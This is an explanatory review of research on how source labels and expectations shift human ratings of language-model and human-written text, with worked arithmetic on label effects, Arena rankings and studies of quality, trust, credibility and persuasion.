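# How expectations and source labels change human ratings of language model outputs

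## What a source label can change in a rating

Companies that build language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to requests, rely on people to score the replies or pick the better of two. These ratings determine which models rank highest and shape how later models write. A rating depends on the text, but it can also depend on where the rater thinks the text came from. Researchers study this influence by changing the source label, a statement shown to the rater about who or what produced the text. The label may be true or false, and it may be as vague as "AI-generated" or as specific as the name of one model. The label effect is the change in a rating that the source label causes when the text stays the same.

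Food scientists and medical researchers have long studied how expectations affect people's judgments, such as how a wine's price affects its ratings or how patients' beliefs about a pill affect their response to it. Their methods work equally well for text.

### How people rate answers, and what the ratings are for

The simplest rating is a score. A typical scale runs from 1, for an answer that is incorrect or unhelpful, to 5, for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Raters more often choose between two answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a visitor writes a request and two models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both as bad, and sees the models' names only after voting.

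Raters score an output against a standard they carry in memory, and that standard can change. It depends partly on how good they expect the source to be before they judge its output. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Voters had probably used better models elsewhere and come to expect more, but the vote log contains no text, so their requests may instead have become harder. Choices seem more stable than scores here, but only because the rising standard affected both answers equally. A label on one answer of a pair can bias the choice between them.

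To turn choices into a ranking, Arena fits a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a single strength:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the strengths of models A and B. Equal strengths give each model half the votes, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger model 73%. Suppose two models are equally strong, but a label adds 0.4 to the apparent strength of one. That model will win about 60% of the votes, and the formula will rank it higher no matter how many votes are collected.

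Training uses the same formula. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow requests. They then collect human choices between answers and use them to fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers and tends to score the chosen ones higher. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A preference-trained model has had this kind of further training towards answers that human raters prefer. The procedure doesn't require the preferred answer to be right. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

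### Labels, texts and writing style

A rating is blinded when the rater isn't told the source. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, three people compared 150 pairs of answers from a model before and after further training, in random order and without knowing which was which. Besides blinding its raters, Arena filters out conversations in which a model's or a company's name appears, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

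Raters who aren't told the source may still guess it, and that guess is the inferred source. In an online test with 50 pictures, *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their own favourite. They may have liked the picture because they thought a person had made it, or the effect may have run the other way. To show that belief about the source changed the rating, the experimenter has to assign the label at random.

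Apart from any effect of source labels, raters tend to favour longer answers and certain kinds of formatting. *VisionArena* (2024) attributes the high rank of one openly available model largely to its response style rather than its capability. Hiding the labels removes their effect but not the preference for style, because raters still see the same text. The two effects can be hard to separate, since style is also a clue to the source. A label therefore influences what raters believe about the source but does not determine it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), which put source labels on written comments, some participants disagreed with the label because the writing did not match their idea of how a person or an AI writes.

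Expectations can also come from advertising. Capability framing means telling users, before they start, that a model is stronger, weaker, newer or older. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that users' impressions depend partly on which model was advertised to them.

### Four designs

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) tested how source labels change which text people prefer. Paid online workers compared a paragraph by a person with a model's rewording of it and picked the more readable one. Without labels, they chose the person's paragraph 48.8% of the time. True labels raised this to 64.8%, and swapped labels, which presented the person's paragraph as the AI's and the AI's as the person's, lowered it to 31.6%.

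These figures allow a neat check. True labels help the person's paragraph and swapped labels hurt it, so if the two pushes are equally strong they cancel in the average. The average is 48.2%, almost exactly the blinded result. The label's own push is half the distance between the two labelled results, or 16.6 percentage points. (The "over 30%" in the paper's summary is a relative increase, from 48.8 to 64.8.)

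The fourth design takes one text and draws its label at random, so that some raters see it as human work and others see the very same words as an AI's. Any systematic gap between the two groups is then a label effect. With at least one text from each source, the design fills a 2 by 2 table. The numbers here are invented average scores on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Label "human" | Label "AI" |
|---|---|---|
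| Text by a person | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Text by a model | 5.8 | 4.8 |

In this made-up example, the text effect is how much higher raters score the model's text than the person's, averaged over the two labels. The difference is 0.8 under the label "human" and 0.2 under "AI", so the text effect is 0.5. The label effect is how much higher they score a text labelled "human" than the same text labelled "AI", averaged over the two texts. That difference is 0.4 for the person's text and 1.0 for the model's, so the label effect is 0.7. The interaction is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, which means the label changes the rating of the model's text more than the rating of the person's.

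If the experimenter had used only true labels, the person's text would have scored 5.0 and the model's 4.8. The person would appear to win by 0.2, even though the model's text scored higher when both texts had the same label. With true labels, the model's score minus the person's is always the text effect minus the label effect, here 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. The size of each effect can't be worked out from that difference alone, because a text effect of −0.2 with no label effect would give the same result. Using only swapped labels has the same problem, because the difference is then the sum of the two effects, 1.2.

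The same arithmetic applies when the two texts are a correct and an incorrect answer. A label causes an acceptance shift if it moves both scores by the same amount, and changes the rater's discrimination if it changes the gap between them.

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) tested how people rate 100 pieces of relationship advice, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Each participant rated five randomly chosen texts, all under the same randomly assigned label. In the first experiment, the human texts averaged 3.64 out of 5 for quality when labelled human and 3.52 when labelled AI, while the GPT-4 texts averaged 4.13 and 3.91. Overall, GPT-4's texts scored 0.44 higher than the human texts, and texts labelled human scored 0.17 higher than texts labelled AI. The label made 0.10 more difference to the GPT-4 texts than to the human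 texts. If every text had carried its true label, GPT-4's lead would have shrunk to 0.27.

The label effect in that experiment was not statistically significant. The label may have been too easy to miss, since 288 of the 931 people who started could not correctly recall afterwards what they had been told about the source. Festor and colleagues excluded these people, so random assignment no longer guarantees matching groups, because people who forget one label may differ from people who forget another. In a second experiment, they repeated the label on every page with a small icon, and they found a significant gap of 0.31.

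Medical researchers have used the same crossing for decades and call it the balanced placebo design. They give some patients a drug and others an inert pill, and within each group they tell some patients that they got the drug and others that they did not. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* explains that the design addresses a weakness in ordinary drug trials, which assume that expectation simply adds to the drug's own effect. If the two interact, subtracting the placebo result gives the wrong estimate of the drug's effect.

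Raters may read something into a missing label, so "no label" is not necessarily a neutral midpoint. In *Know Your Author* (2026), a study of short fiction, unlabelled stories got the lowest average rating (4.37, against 4.52 with an AI label and 4.72 with a human one), although the differences were too small to rule out chance. A label can also convey more than the source. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) began with labels that set GPT-4 against the celebrated French writer Queneau, so his fame could have explained the bias towards human authorship. The bias was about as large when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored".

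### Assimilation and contrast

An expectation can move a rating away from what the person expected or towards it, which is called assimilation. In *How context alters value*, Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017) found assimilation when they gave 30 people identical wines with different prices on the screen. People rated the taste at 5.21 on average when the price was €18 and 4.19 when it was €3. In a blind tasting a week later, the average was 5.03. Without that baseline, the study could not have shown that the low price lowered ratings much more than the high price raised them.

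In a contrast effect, the rating moves away from the expectation because the surprise or disappointment is too big to overlook. Vanek, Zhuang and Larsen (2026), in *Hedonic contrast under misleading labels*, describe an older experiment in which people found a pleasant fruit drink even more pleasant after hearing that it was cough syrup flavouring. They say that small or unnoticed mismatches produce assimilation, where the rating moves toward the expectation, and that large, obvious ones produce contrast. A flattering label could then raise the score of a passable answer and lower the score of a plainly bad one, and an average over both might show no label effect.

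Food researchers test for assimilation with three ratings: one blind, one from the description alone and one with the description while tasting. *Winemaking Byproducts as Source of Antioxidant Components* reports averages of 50.9, 56.8 and 52.2, respectively, for foods enriched with grape extract. People whose expectations exceeded their blind rating also tended to raise their final rating more, which the study counts as assimilation. This method somewhat overstates assimilation because the blind rating is subtracted on both sides of the comparison, so a person who happens to give a low blind rating will seem to show assimilation by chance alone.

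### Changed perception, or a helpful participant

Someone who scores a text lower under the label "AI" may really find it worse, or may have guessed what the experimenter wants and provided it. Psychologists call cues that reveal a study's purpose demand characteristics, a term from Martin Orne. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* recounts that Orne noticed how eager participants were to play the "good subject". Label studies seem vulnerable to this. Zhu and colleagues' workers saw "Human Generated" next to "AI Generated" and could easily have guessed the purpose. Festor and colleagues' participants each saw only one kind of label, which makes the purpose harder to guess.

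Participants' guesses about a study's hypothesis may have little effect on their behavior. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what result the researchers expected. In one experiment, people divided a dollar with a stranger. Among those told that the researchers expected generous giving, 57% later named generosity as the hypothesis, compared with 14% of those told nothing. The informed group gave 35 cents on average and the uninformed group gave 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all three experiments, effects larger than 0.20 standard deviations were very unlikely.

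That bound is useful, but it does not remove the doubt about every label study. The quality gap in Festor and colleagues' second experiment was 0.26 of a standard deviation, only slightly above the bound. People may also hold firmer views about sharing money than about a stranger's prose, and Woodley and colleagues acknowledge that responses to ambiguous tasks could be easier to sway.

In the wine study, Schmidt and colleagues scanned participants' brains as they tasted, before they gave a rating. Activity in regions that track reward partly accounted for the effect of price. This suggests that price changed the experience as well as the rating, but it doesn't prove it, because the same regions also respond to rewards that a person only expects.

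Wrong answers are hard to rate accurately with any of these methods, because a rater who cannot check an answer has to rely on other cues, such as fluent or confident wording. A source label is another such cue, so it can change a wrong answer's score without helping the rater notice the error.

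## The same text labelled human or AI: ratings of quality

Raters have no answer key for how well a text reads, so the source label can easily influence their judgment. In most experiments, people rate the same text higher when it is labelled "human" than when it is labelled "AI". The gap varies several-fold between experiments, and researchers disagree about whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them.

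### Rewordings, summaries and arguments

The study by Zhu and colleagues had three tasks, all done by paid workers. In the rewording test, workers chose the more readable of two paragraphs. In the second task, they read a news article and chose the better of two short summaries, one by a person and one by a model. In the third, they chose between two paragraphs arguing for the same claim, for instance that self-driving cars should replace human drivers. The model texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small version of Llama in August 2024. Three workers judged each of 600 pairs per task under each labelling condition, making 16,200 choices in all. Nobody could take part in two conditions of the same task. The table gives the share of choices that went to the person's text.

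| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summary | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Argument | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

True labels raised the person's share by 15 or 16 percentage points in every task. The effect of the label alone, which is half the difference between the last two columns, is about 17 points for rewordings, 19 for summaries and 16 for arguments. It was between 15 and 19 points whichever model wrote the competing text.

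Zhu and colleagues conclude that workers without labels could not tell the sources apart. That holds for the rewordings and the arguments, where half of the guesses were wrong. For the summaries, only 43.1% were wrong, which is unlikely to be due to chance with 1,800 guesses. Before choosing a favourite, these workers also had to guess which text a person had written, so they knew that an AI had written the other.

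It is less clear why people favoured the "human" label. Raters may expect models to make things up. Zhu and colleagues checked a sample of the outputs for invented facts and noticed none, but a rater who expects errors can mark a text down without finding any. The researchers suspect "human ego" but did not test this. Their screening of workers may also have enlarged the effect, because a worker in a hurry can save time by following the label. They admitted anyone with an approval rate above 80% on earlier jobs and threw out only answers that took less than 20 seconds.

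### Thirty versions of a bus ride

The effect was less than half as large in *The human-authorship halo*, a literary experiment by Haverals and Martin. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney version and a science-fiction version. For each style, GPT-4 rewrote the plainest version from a one-line instruction, and the researchers did not select the best outputs. Each of 556 people then saw five pairs of human and GPT-4 passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style. About a third saw no labels and no mention of AI, and the others saw either true or swapped labels.

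People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with swapped ones. The reported label effect is the distance between the two labelled results:

61.5 − 47.8 = 13.7 percentage points

True labels lowered the share for GPT-4's passage by 7.5 points from the blinded figure (55.3 to 47.8), and swapped labels raised it by 6.2 (55.3 to 61.5). Each share has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the two effects could well be equal in size. The gap between the true-label and swapped-label shares is 13.7 points, and half of that, about 7 points, is the figure to compare with the 16 to 19 in the earlier tasks.

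Every labelled pair carried both labels, so the 7.5 isn't necessarily a penalty for the "AI" label, nor the 6.2 a bonus for the "human" one. A reader who switches to the passage marked "human" may have been attracted by that label or put off by the other one.

Blinded readers had a small but statistically significant preference for GPT-4's passages, but that preference disappeared when the passages were correctly labelled.

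Queneau's fame may account for part of this, since the labels named him. Haverals and Martin tested plainer labels only with language models as judges.

Readers who saw labels also decided faster, in about 90 seconds against 115.7 without them, as one would expect if they used the label as a shortcut. The lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, seemed to be an exception to the label effect. The letter here was "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. When it was correctly labelled as AI, 12 of 31 people chose it, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labelled as human. Readers may be less influenced by a label when they can check the text against a rule, though numbers this small could easily be misleading. The largest label effects, which reached 33 points, call for the same caution. With about 30 people per style and condition, chance alone would produce a spread like that even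 if the label mattered equally in every style.

### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

Asking people to choose between two labelled texts draws their attention to the labels. Raj, Berg and Seamans avoided this in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) by giving each person one text with one label. They ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. In 15 of the experiments, ChatGPT had written the poems and stories. The researchers told some readers this and told others that the author was a poet or, more often, "a participant in a prior study".

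*Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), a working paper from the first months of the project, reported that the AI label had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories and lowered ratings only for emotional first-person poems. Across the whole series of experiments, the label also lowered ratings of ordinary prose. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, published by Berg's business school, Michigan Ross, gives the average drop as 6.2%. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary written for publishers, gives the effect as 0.24 of a standard deviation and reports that it was individually significant in 14 of the 16 experiments.

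A simple two-label experiment needs about 270 people under each label to detect an effect of that size four times out of five, so a null result from a smaller study is weak evidence that the label has no effect.

Much of the series consists of attempts to increase, reduce or eliminate the penalty. The *Online Appendix* to the paper describes each attempt, including those that failed.

| What the researchers changed | People per experiment | What happened to the penalty |
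|---|---|---|
| First person instead of third | 1,342 (poems), 2,753 (prose) | Larger for enjoyment of poems, no reliable change for prose |
| Alien characters instead of human ones | 2,739, then 3,510 | Smaller for creativity and enjoyment, but not in the repeat |
| Asking for a judgment of coherence instead of artistry | 3,590 | No change |
| An article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities, read first | 1,526 | No change |
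| Describing the AI in human terms, with a name and gender | 864 to 1,799 | Larger in one experiment, no change in four |
| Crediting a person who used AI as a tool | 665 to 1,799 | Ratings about as low as for AI alone, in four experiments |

A pretest had confirmed that the article on emotional abilities raised readers' opinion of what AI can do emotionally, yet readers still rated the story lower. A low opinion of AI's abilities therefore probably doesn't fully explain the lower ratings.

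The last row suggests that readers don't rate a text higher when its label says "with the help of AI" instead of "by AI". In one experiment, the same ChatGPT stories had an average appeal of 5.76 when readers believed a person had written them alone, 5.44 when they believed an AI had written them alone, and 5.32 when they believed a person had used an AI. The two lower figures don't differ significantly.

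For their final experiment, Raj and his co-authors replaced the ChatGPT stories with five prize-winning ones from 2018 to 2022. Appeal averaged 4.94 under the human label, 4.58 under the AI label and 4.64 under the collaboration label. These stories were presumably written without AI, so poor machine writing can't explain the gap. But the label mattered much less than the story. After adjusting for which story people read, the AI label lowered appeal by 0.39, while the best-liked and least-liked stories differed by about 2.6.

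Raj and colleagues attribute the penalty to authenticity. Readers who saw an AI label also rated the writing as less authentic, and in the experiment with prize-winning stories, adjusting for that rating shrank the penalty from 0.39 to 0.07. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people rated authenticity and appeal in the same session, after seeing the label, so a reader put off by the label could have rated the story lower on both. A similar adjustment for how emotionally capable the author seemed turned the penalty into a bonus of 0.21, but few people would conclude that the AI label improves a story.

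The lower scores don't always carry over into behaviour. Abel gave 654 people part of a short story labelled as human or AI work and asked how much they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish it. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story but didn't change how long they spent reading or how much money or work they would give to read on, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more. In one experiment by Raj and his co-authors, readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample, and the label had no significant effect on whether they did. Small differences may not show up when the stakes are this low. Still, ratings partly express an attitude towards AI, and people don't necessarily act on that attitude.

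### Disclosed help with essays and stories

"Written by AI" can mean anything from polishing a sentence to writing a complete draft. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) distinguished between these uses. They collected 407 short essays and stories from online workers. Some writers worked alone, some used ChatGPT only to polish their own drafts, and some had ChatGPT write the first draft and then directed the revisions. The researchers then asked 786 other people to rate six pieces each, out of five stars. They told about half of these raters, chosen at random, how the writer had used AI.

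Disclosing that ChatGPT had written the draft lowered the ratings of both essays and stories. Disclosing that it had only polished the text lowered the ratings of stories (p = 0.011), but the drop for essays was not significant. This doesn't establish that the two drops differ, and a p-value of 0.011 is not strong evidence among several tests. If they do differ, it may be because readers expect the sentences of a story, more than those of an argument, to be the writer's own. Li and colleagues suggest that raters give less credit when they believe a writer put in less effort, which would explain why disclosing drafting lowered ratings more than disclosing polishing.

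The effect of disclosure also varied considerably among raters. Those who felt confident about their own writing rated essays that ChatGPT had drafted 0.32 stars lower and stories it had polished 0.18 stars lower. Less confident raters scored the drafted essays 0.23 stars lower, and their other ratings did not change significantly. Disclosure widened the spread of scores for the same piece, significantly so for drafted essays and polished stories. It reduced the share of ChatGPT-drafted essays among the highest rated but hardly changed the ranking of the stories.

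These results come from an older model, GPT-3.5, and from a time when fewer people had used a language model. Familiarity with ChatGPT seemed to matter. Ratings of drafted pieces dropped mainly among raters who didn't know it well, while ratings of polished stories dropped mainly among those who did.

### Answers to everyday questions

*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found the smallest shift of the choice experiments. It used 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, such as how to undo a change in a programming tool and what started the Second World War. For each question, participants chose between an answer by a person and an answer by one of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 846 participants, 401 could see which answer was the model's.

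People chose the human answer 29% of the time without labels and 33% of the time with true labels. This change of about 4 points was much smaller than the 15 or 16 points in the rewording, summary and argument tasks. The human answers were shorter, averaging 265 words against 283 to 351 for the four models, which may have lost them votes with or without labels.

The paper also reports that disclosure changed men's choices but not women's, and programmers' choices more than other people's. These details deserve little weight because the paper calculated statistical error by grouping participants by gender, which leaves only two or three groups, too few for the usual formulas to be reliable. The overall shift from 29% to 33% doesn't depend on that calculation, but it is small enough to remain somewhat uncertain, since each person made several choices.

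### Marking AI down or marking humans up

All of these gaps could arise because the label "AI" lowers ratings, because the label "human" raises them, or both. If "AI" lowers ratings, a company that labels its AI texts will get lower ratings than if it had left them unlabelled. If only the "human" label has an effect, the company loses nothing by labelling, but its competitors can gain by advertising human authors.

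Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, argued that people favour work they know is human rather than marking down work they know involved AI. They compared persuasive content from human experts, from GPT-4 and from combinations of the two. People who didn't know the sources tended to rate the AI content higher. Disclosing the sources narrowed the gap, mostly by raising the ratings of the experts' work. Learning that AI was involved made little difference.

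Li and colleagues found that telling raters a writer had worked without AI did not significantly raise ratings, while telling them ChatGPT had written the draft lowered them. This contradicts Zhang and Gosline's results, which may be because the two studies described the human writers differently. Zhang and Gosline told raters that the human was an expert, which is itself a recommendation, whereas Li and colleagues said only that an anonymous online worker had written the piece unaided.

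Both conclusions depend on the group that saw no label, and what that group assumes about the source can decide the answer. Imagine that readers give a story 5.0 on average when they believe a person wrote it and 4.6 when they believe an AI did. If nine in ten unlabelled readers assume a human author and rate accordingly, their average is

0.9 × 5.0 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 4.96

If readers rate a text 5.0 on average when it is labelled "human" and 4.6 when it is labelled "AI", the total label effect is 0.4. The average for the same text without a label depends on who readers assume wrote it. If nine in ten assume a human, the unlabelled average is 4.96. The label "human" then seems to add only 0.04 and the label "AI" to take away 0.36, which looks like aversion to AI. If nine in ten assume an AI instead, the unlabelled average is 4.64. The label "human" then seems to add 0.36 and the label "AI" to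 take away 0.04, which looks like favouritism towards humans, even though the readers' tastes and the total label effect are the same in both cases.

This probably matters in the study of disclosed assistance. Li and colleagues told every rater, including those who saw no disclosure, that workers on a crowdsourcing site had submitted the pieces. Most raters would have assumed the writer was human, so the words "without AI" added little information. The answer could also change over time. If readers suspect AI more often now than they did in 2023, unlabelled texts will score closer to texts labelled "AI", and new experiments will show more favouritism and less aversion even if attitudes haven't changed.

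The creative-writing series also can't show whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them, because it had no unlabelled group. Its appendix calls one group "blind", but those readers were told that a person had written the text. Neither effect would explain the low scores of the unlabelled stories in *Know Your Author*, though those scores could be due to chance.

With an unlabelled group, researchers can measure how much a particular label changes the ratings people would otherwise give in the same setting, and see which text people prefer without a label. To learn why the label changes ratings, they would also need to know who the unlabelled group thought had written the text.

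### Where the effects are large and where they are small

Percentage points are an awkward way to compare the choice experiments, because a text that already wins most votes has less room to gain. The Bradley–Terry formula offers a common scale. Suppose that the "human" label, set beside an "AI" label, adds a fixed amount L to a text's lead in strength. True labels add L to the lead of the person's text and swapped labels subtract it. Writing p for the share that chose the person's text,

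L = ½ × [ln(p_true / (1 − p_true)) − ln(p_swapped / (1 − p_swapped))]

For the rewordings, the shares of 64.8% and 31.6% give L = 0.69. If two texts were equally good, the one labelled "human" would get 1 / (1 + e^−0.69), or about 67%, of the votes. The experiment with everyday questions had no swapped labels, so its L is the change from no labels to true labels.

| Texts | L | Votes for the "human" text if both were equally good |
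|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.81 | 69% |
| Reworded encyclopedia paragraphs | 0.69 | 67% |
| Short arguments | 0.67 | 66% |
| Exercises in literary style | 0.28 | 57% |
| Answers to everyday questions | 0.17 | 54% |

The creative-writing series isn't in the table because its readers didn't compare two texts. But if ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.24 standard deviations means that a reader told a text is by a human gives it a higher score than a reader told it is by an AI about 57% of the time, which is similar to the result for the literary exercises.

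The largest effects are for news summaries and reworded encyclopedia entries, which call for little imagination. This is not what one would expect if people objected mainly to machines doing creative work. Comparisons within a single experiment, which keep the raters and labels the same, find only modest differences between kinds of text. Label effects were similar across the three tasks that Zhu and colleagues gave their workers. In the creative-writing series, they did not differ consistently between poetry and prose, first and third person, or happy and sad topics. The contrast between polished stories and polished essays is the clearest sign that genre matters, though not a strong one.

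How much the texts differ may matter more. A person's summary and a model's summary of the same article contain nearly the same facts in about 40 words, so a worker who has to pick one has little besides the label to go on. Two answers to a question about antidepressants can differ in length, content and usefulness, and the label changed few votes in that case. The same reasoning fits the prize-winning stories, where the choice of story changed ratings several times as much as the label did, and the lipogram, where readers could count the forbidden letters. No experiment has yet varied how close two texts are in quality while keeping the raters and labels the same, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

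## The same text labelled human or AI: trust, credibility and persuasion

Someone who receives an apology can find it well written and still think less of the sender after learning that ChatGPT composed it. The word "trust" covers several judgments, and a source label can change one of them without changing the others. Trust in the author is a belief about the person or program behind a text, such as how competent, honest or well-meaning it is. Message credibility is how accurate and believable the text itself seems. Change of opinion is the difference between readers' views on the topic before and after reading. Willingness to act is how ready they are to act on the text, such as by following its advice or sharing it.

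In most experiments, the label "AI" lowers readers' opinion of the author. It also tends to make news seem slightly less credible. There is little evidence that it makes an argument less persuasive.

### The author and the text

Rae compared judgments of a text with judgments of its creator in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024). The texts were news reports, descriptions of science museums, posts about mental health, and jokes, all produced without AI. Each of 1,641 people rated three texts of one kind. The three texts were labelled with a person's name, a person's name "with AI assistance", and "AI-generated", in a random arrangement. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

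| Rating | Person | Person with AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the text | 3.36 | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| How qualified the creator seemed | 3.34 | 3.26 | 3.23 |
| How much effort went into it (without jokes) | 3.24 | 3.18 | 3.12 |

The differences in satisfaction and qualification were statistically significant, and the difference in effort was borderline. The label had no significant effect on how original, well presented or trustworthy the texts seemed, or on how likely people were to share them. This doesn't prove that the label affected some ratings more than others, since even the significant drops were under a tenth of a standard deviation. But with this many people, Rae would probably have detected an effect on trustworthiness as large as the 0.24 standard deviation effect in the creative-writing experiments.

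Rae expected the AI label to harm news the most and jokes the least, but found no such pattern. When people explained their choice of text, hardly anyone mentioned the source. Some, for instance, chose the article on anxiety because they suffered from it.

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) asked 261 people in Japan to rate only the author, not the text. GPT-4o had written all the texts, which ranged from encyclopedia entries to letters of gratitude. Participants read a text and rated its supposed human author, then rated the author again after they were told that an AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of it, from 0 to 100. The higher the percentage, the more their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell.

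After learning that AI had contributed to a text, readers lowered their ratings of the writer's trustworthiness more for personal letters and emails than for descriptive texts such as encyclopedia entries, but they lowered their ratings of competence less. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology after learning that AI had contributed a tenth of it. Readers answered the same questions immediately before and after the disclosure, which may have enlarged these changes by hinting at the expected answer.

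Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on trust in people who disclose that they used AI. According to Nakano and colleagues, this research found that disclosure lowers trust, but less so among people with a favourable view of AI.

Readers who think less of an author for using AI aren't necessarily mistaken. Someone who has ChatGPT write a thank-you letter has probably put less effort into it, and the label lets the reader know that. The label doesn't make the facts in a text less true, but if one source makes more errors than another, it can still be reasonable to consider the source when judging facts that are hard to check.

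### News and the credibility penalty

The largest body of evidence on credibility concerns news. Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 results from 31 studies in a meta-analysis, which averages findings across studies to get a more precise estimate. Participants rated both the source and the message as slightly less credible when news was labelled as AI work rather than human work. Both differences were statistically significant.

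The researchers tested three explanations for why the penalty varied between studies. How much a topic involved values and how participants thought about the source both had effects in the expected direction, but neither effect was significant. Only the true author made a significant difference. The penalty was larger when people had written the articles than when an AI had, so the smaller penalty is more relevant to a newsroom that labels its AI articles truthfully. However, the studies that used human articles may also have differed in their topics or labels, so the true author may not be the cause. Festor and colleagues found no such pattern for relationship advice.

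An earlier meta-analysis of 30 experiments, Wang and Huang's *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, also found a small drop in credibility, but no overall effect on how people evaluated the news. Evaluations did fall for social and political topics. The two reviews probably share some experiments, so their agreement on credibility is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

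Individual news studies also find that an AI label affects some judgements more than others. Park and Molla found that the label lowered credibility on every topic they tested, while its effects on readability and newsworthiness depended on the topic. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which readers found AI-labelled articles less trustworthy even though they judged them accurate and fair. In another experiment, the label made news less credible whatever the topic, but made people less willing to share only political news. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) likewise reports that the label had limited effects beyond lowering perceived accuracy.

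### Changing people's minds

A text that seems less credible may still change readers' opinions. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a persuasive message by GPT-4o and rated their support again. The researchers chose four issues on which few people have firm views, such as salaries for college athletes, to give the messages a good chance of persuading people. They randomly attributed the message to "an expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or gave no source.

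The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The shift was 1.04 points smaller under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger. The shifts under the AI label and no label differed by only 0.11 points. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people found the message or whether they intended to share it. About 95% of those who saw the AI label and 89% of those who saw the human label believed it.

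These results rule out a large effect but not a moderate one. If the true difference were 2.89 points, the AI label would remove about 30% of the average persuasive effect:

2.89 / 9.74 ≈ 0.30

The best estimate is about 11%. When Gallegos and colleagues left out the people who had not believed their label, the difference grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. This is not necessarily a better estimate, because people who doubted that a person had written the message may also have found it less convincing, so leaving them out could raise the average for the human label.

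The comparison with no label is the most relevant to a law that requires labels on AI texts, because human texts would stay unlabelled. But 31% of people who saw no label already believed that an AI had written the message, 39% believed that a person had, and the rest were unsure, so the AI label could change the beliefs of only about two-thirds of readers. *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a policy brief on the experiment from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concluded that labels may make the source clearer but are not enough to protect people from manipulation.

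Gallegos and colleagues also looked at five characteristics of the participants, including education and political party. Only age seemed to matter, with older people reacting more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. This result was only just significant after correction for multiple tests.

Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, asked 142 young adults how strongly 30 short messages discouraged them from vaping. These ratings show how persuasive people found the messages, but don't measure whether the messages persuaded them. Half the messages were tweets by people and half came from Bloom, an openly available language model. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI messages averaged 4.31 without labels and 4.23 with true labels, while the tweets averaged 4.18 and 4.21. The labels significantly narrowed the gap between the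 two sources, although neither source's average changed significantly by itself. The labels also did not significantly change how people ranked the messages from best to worst.

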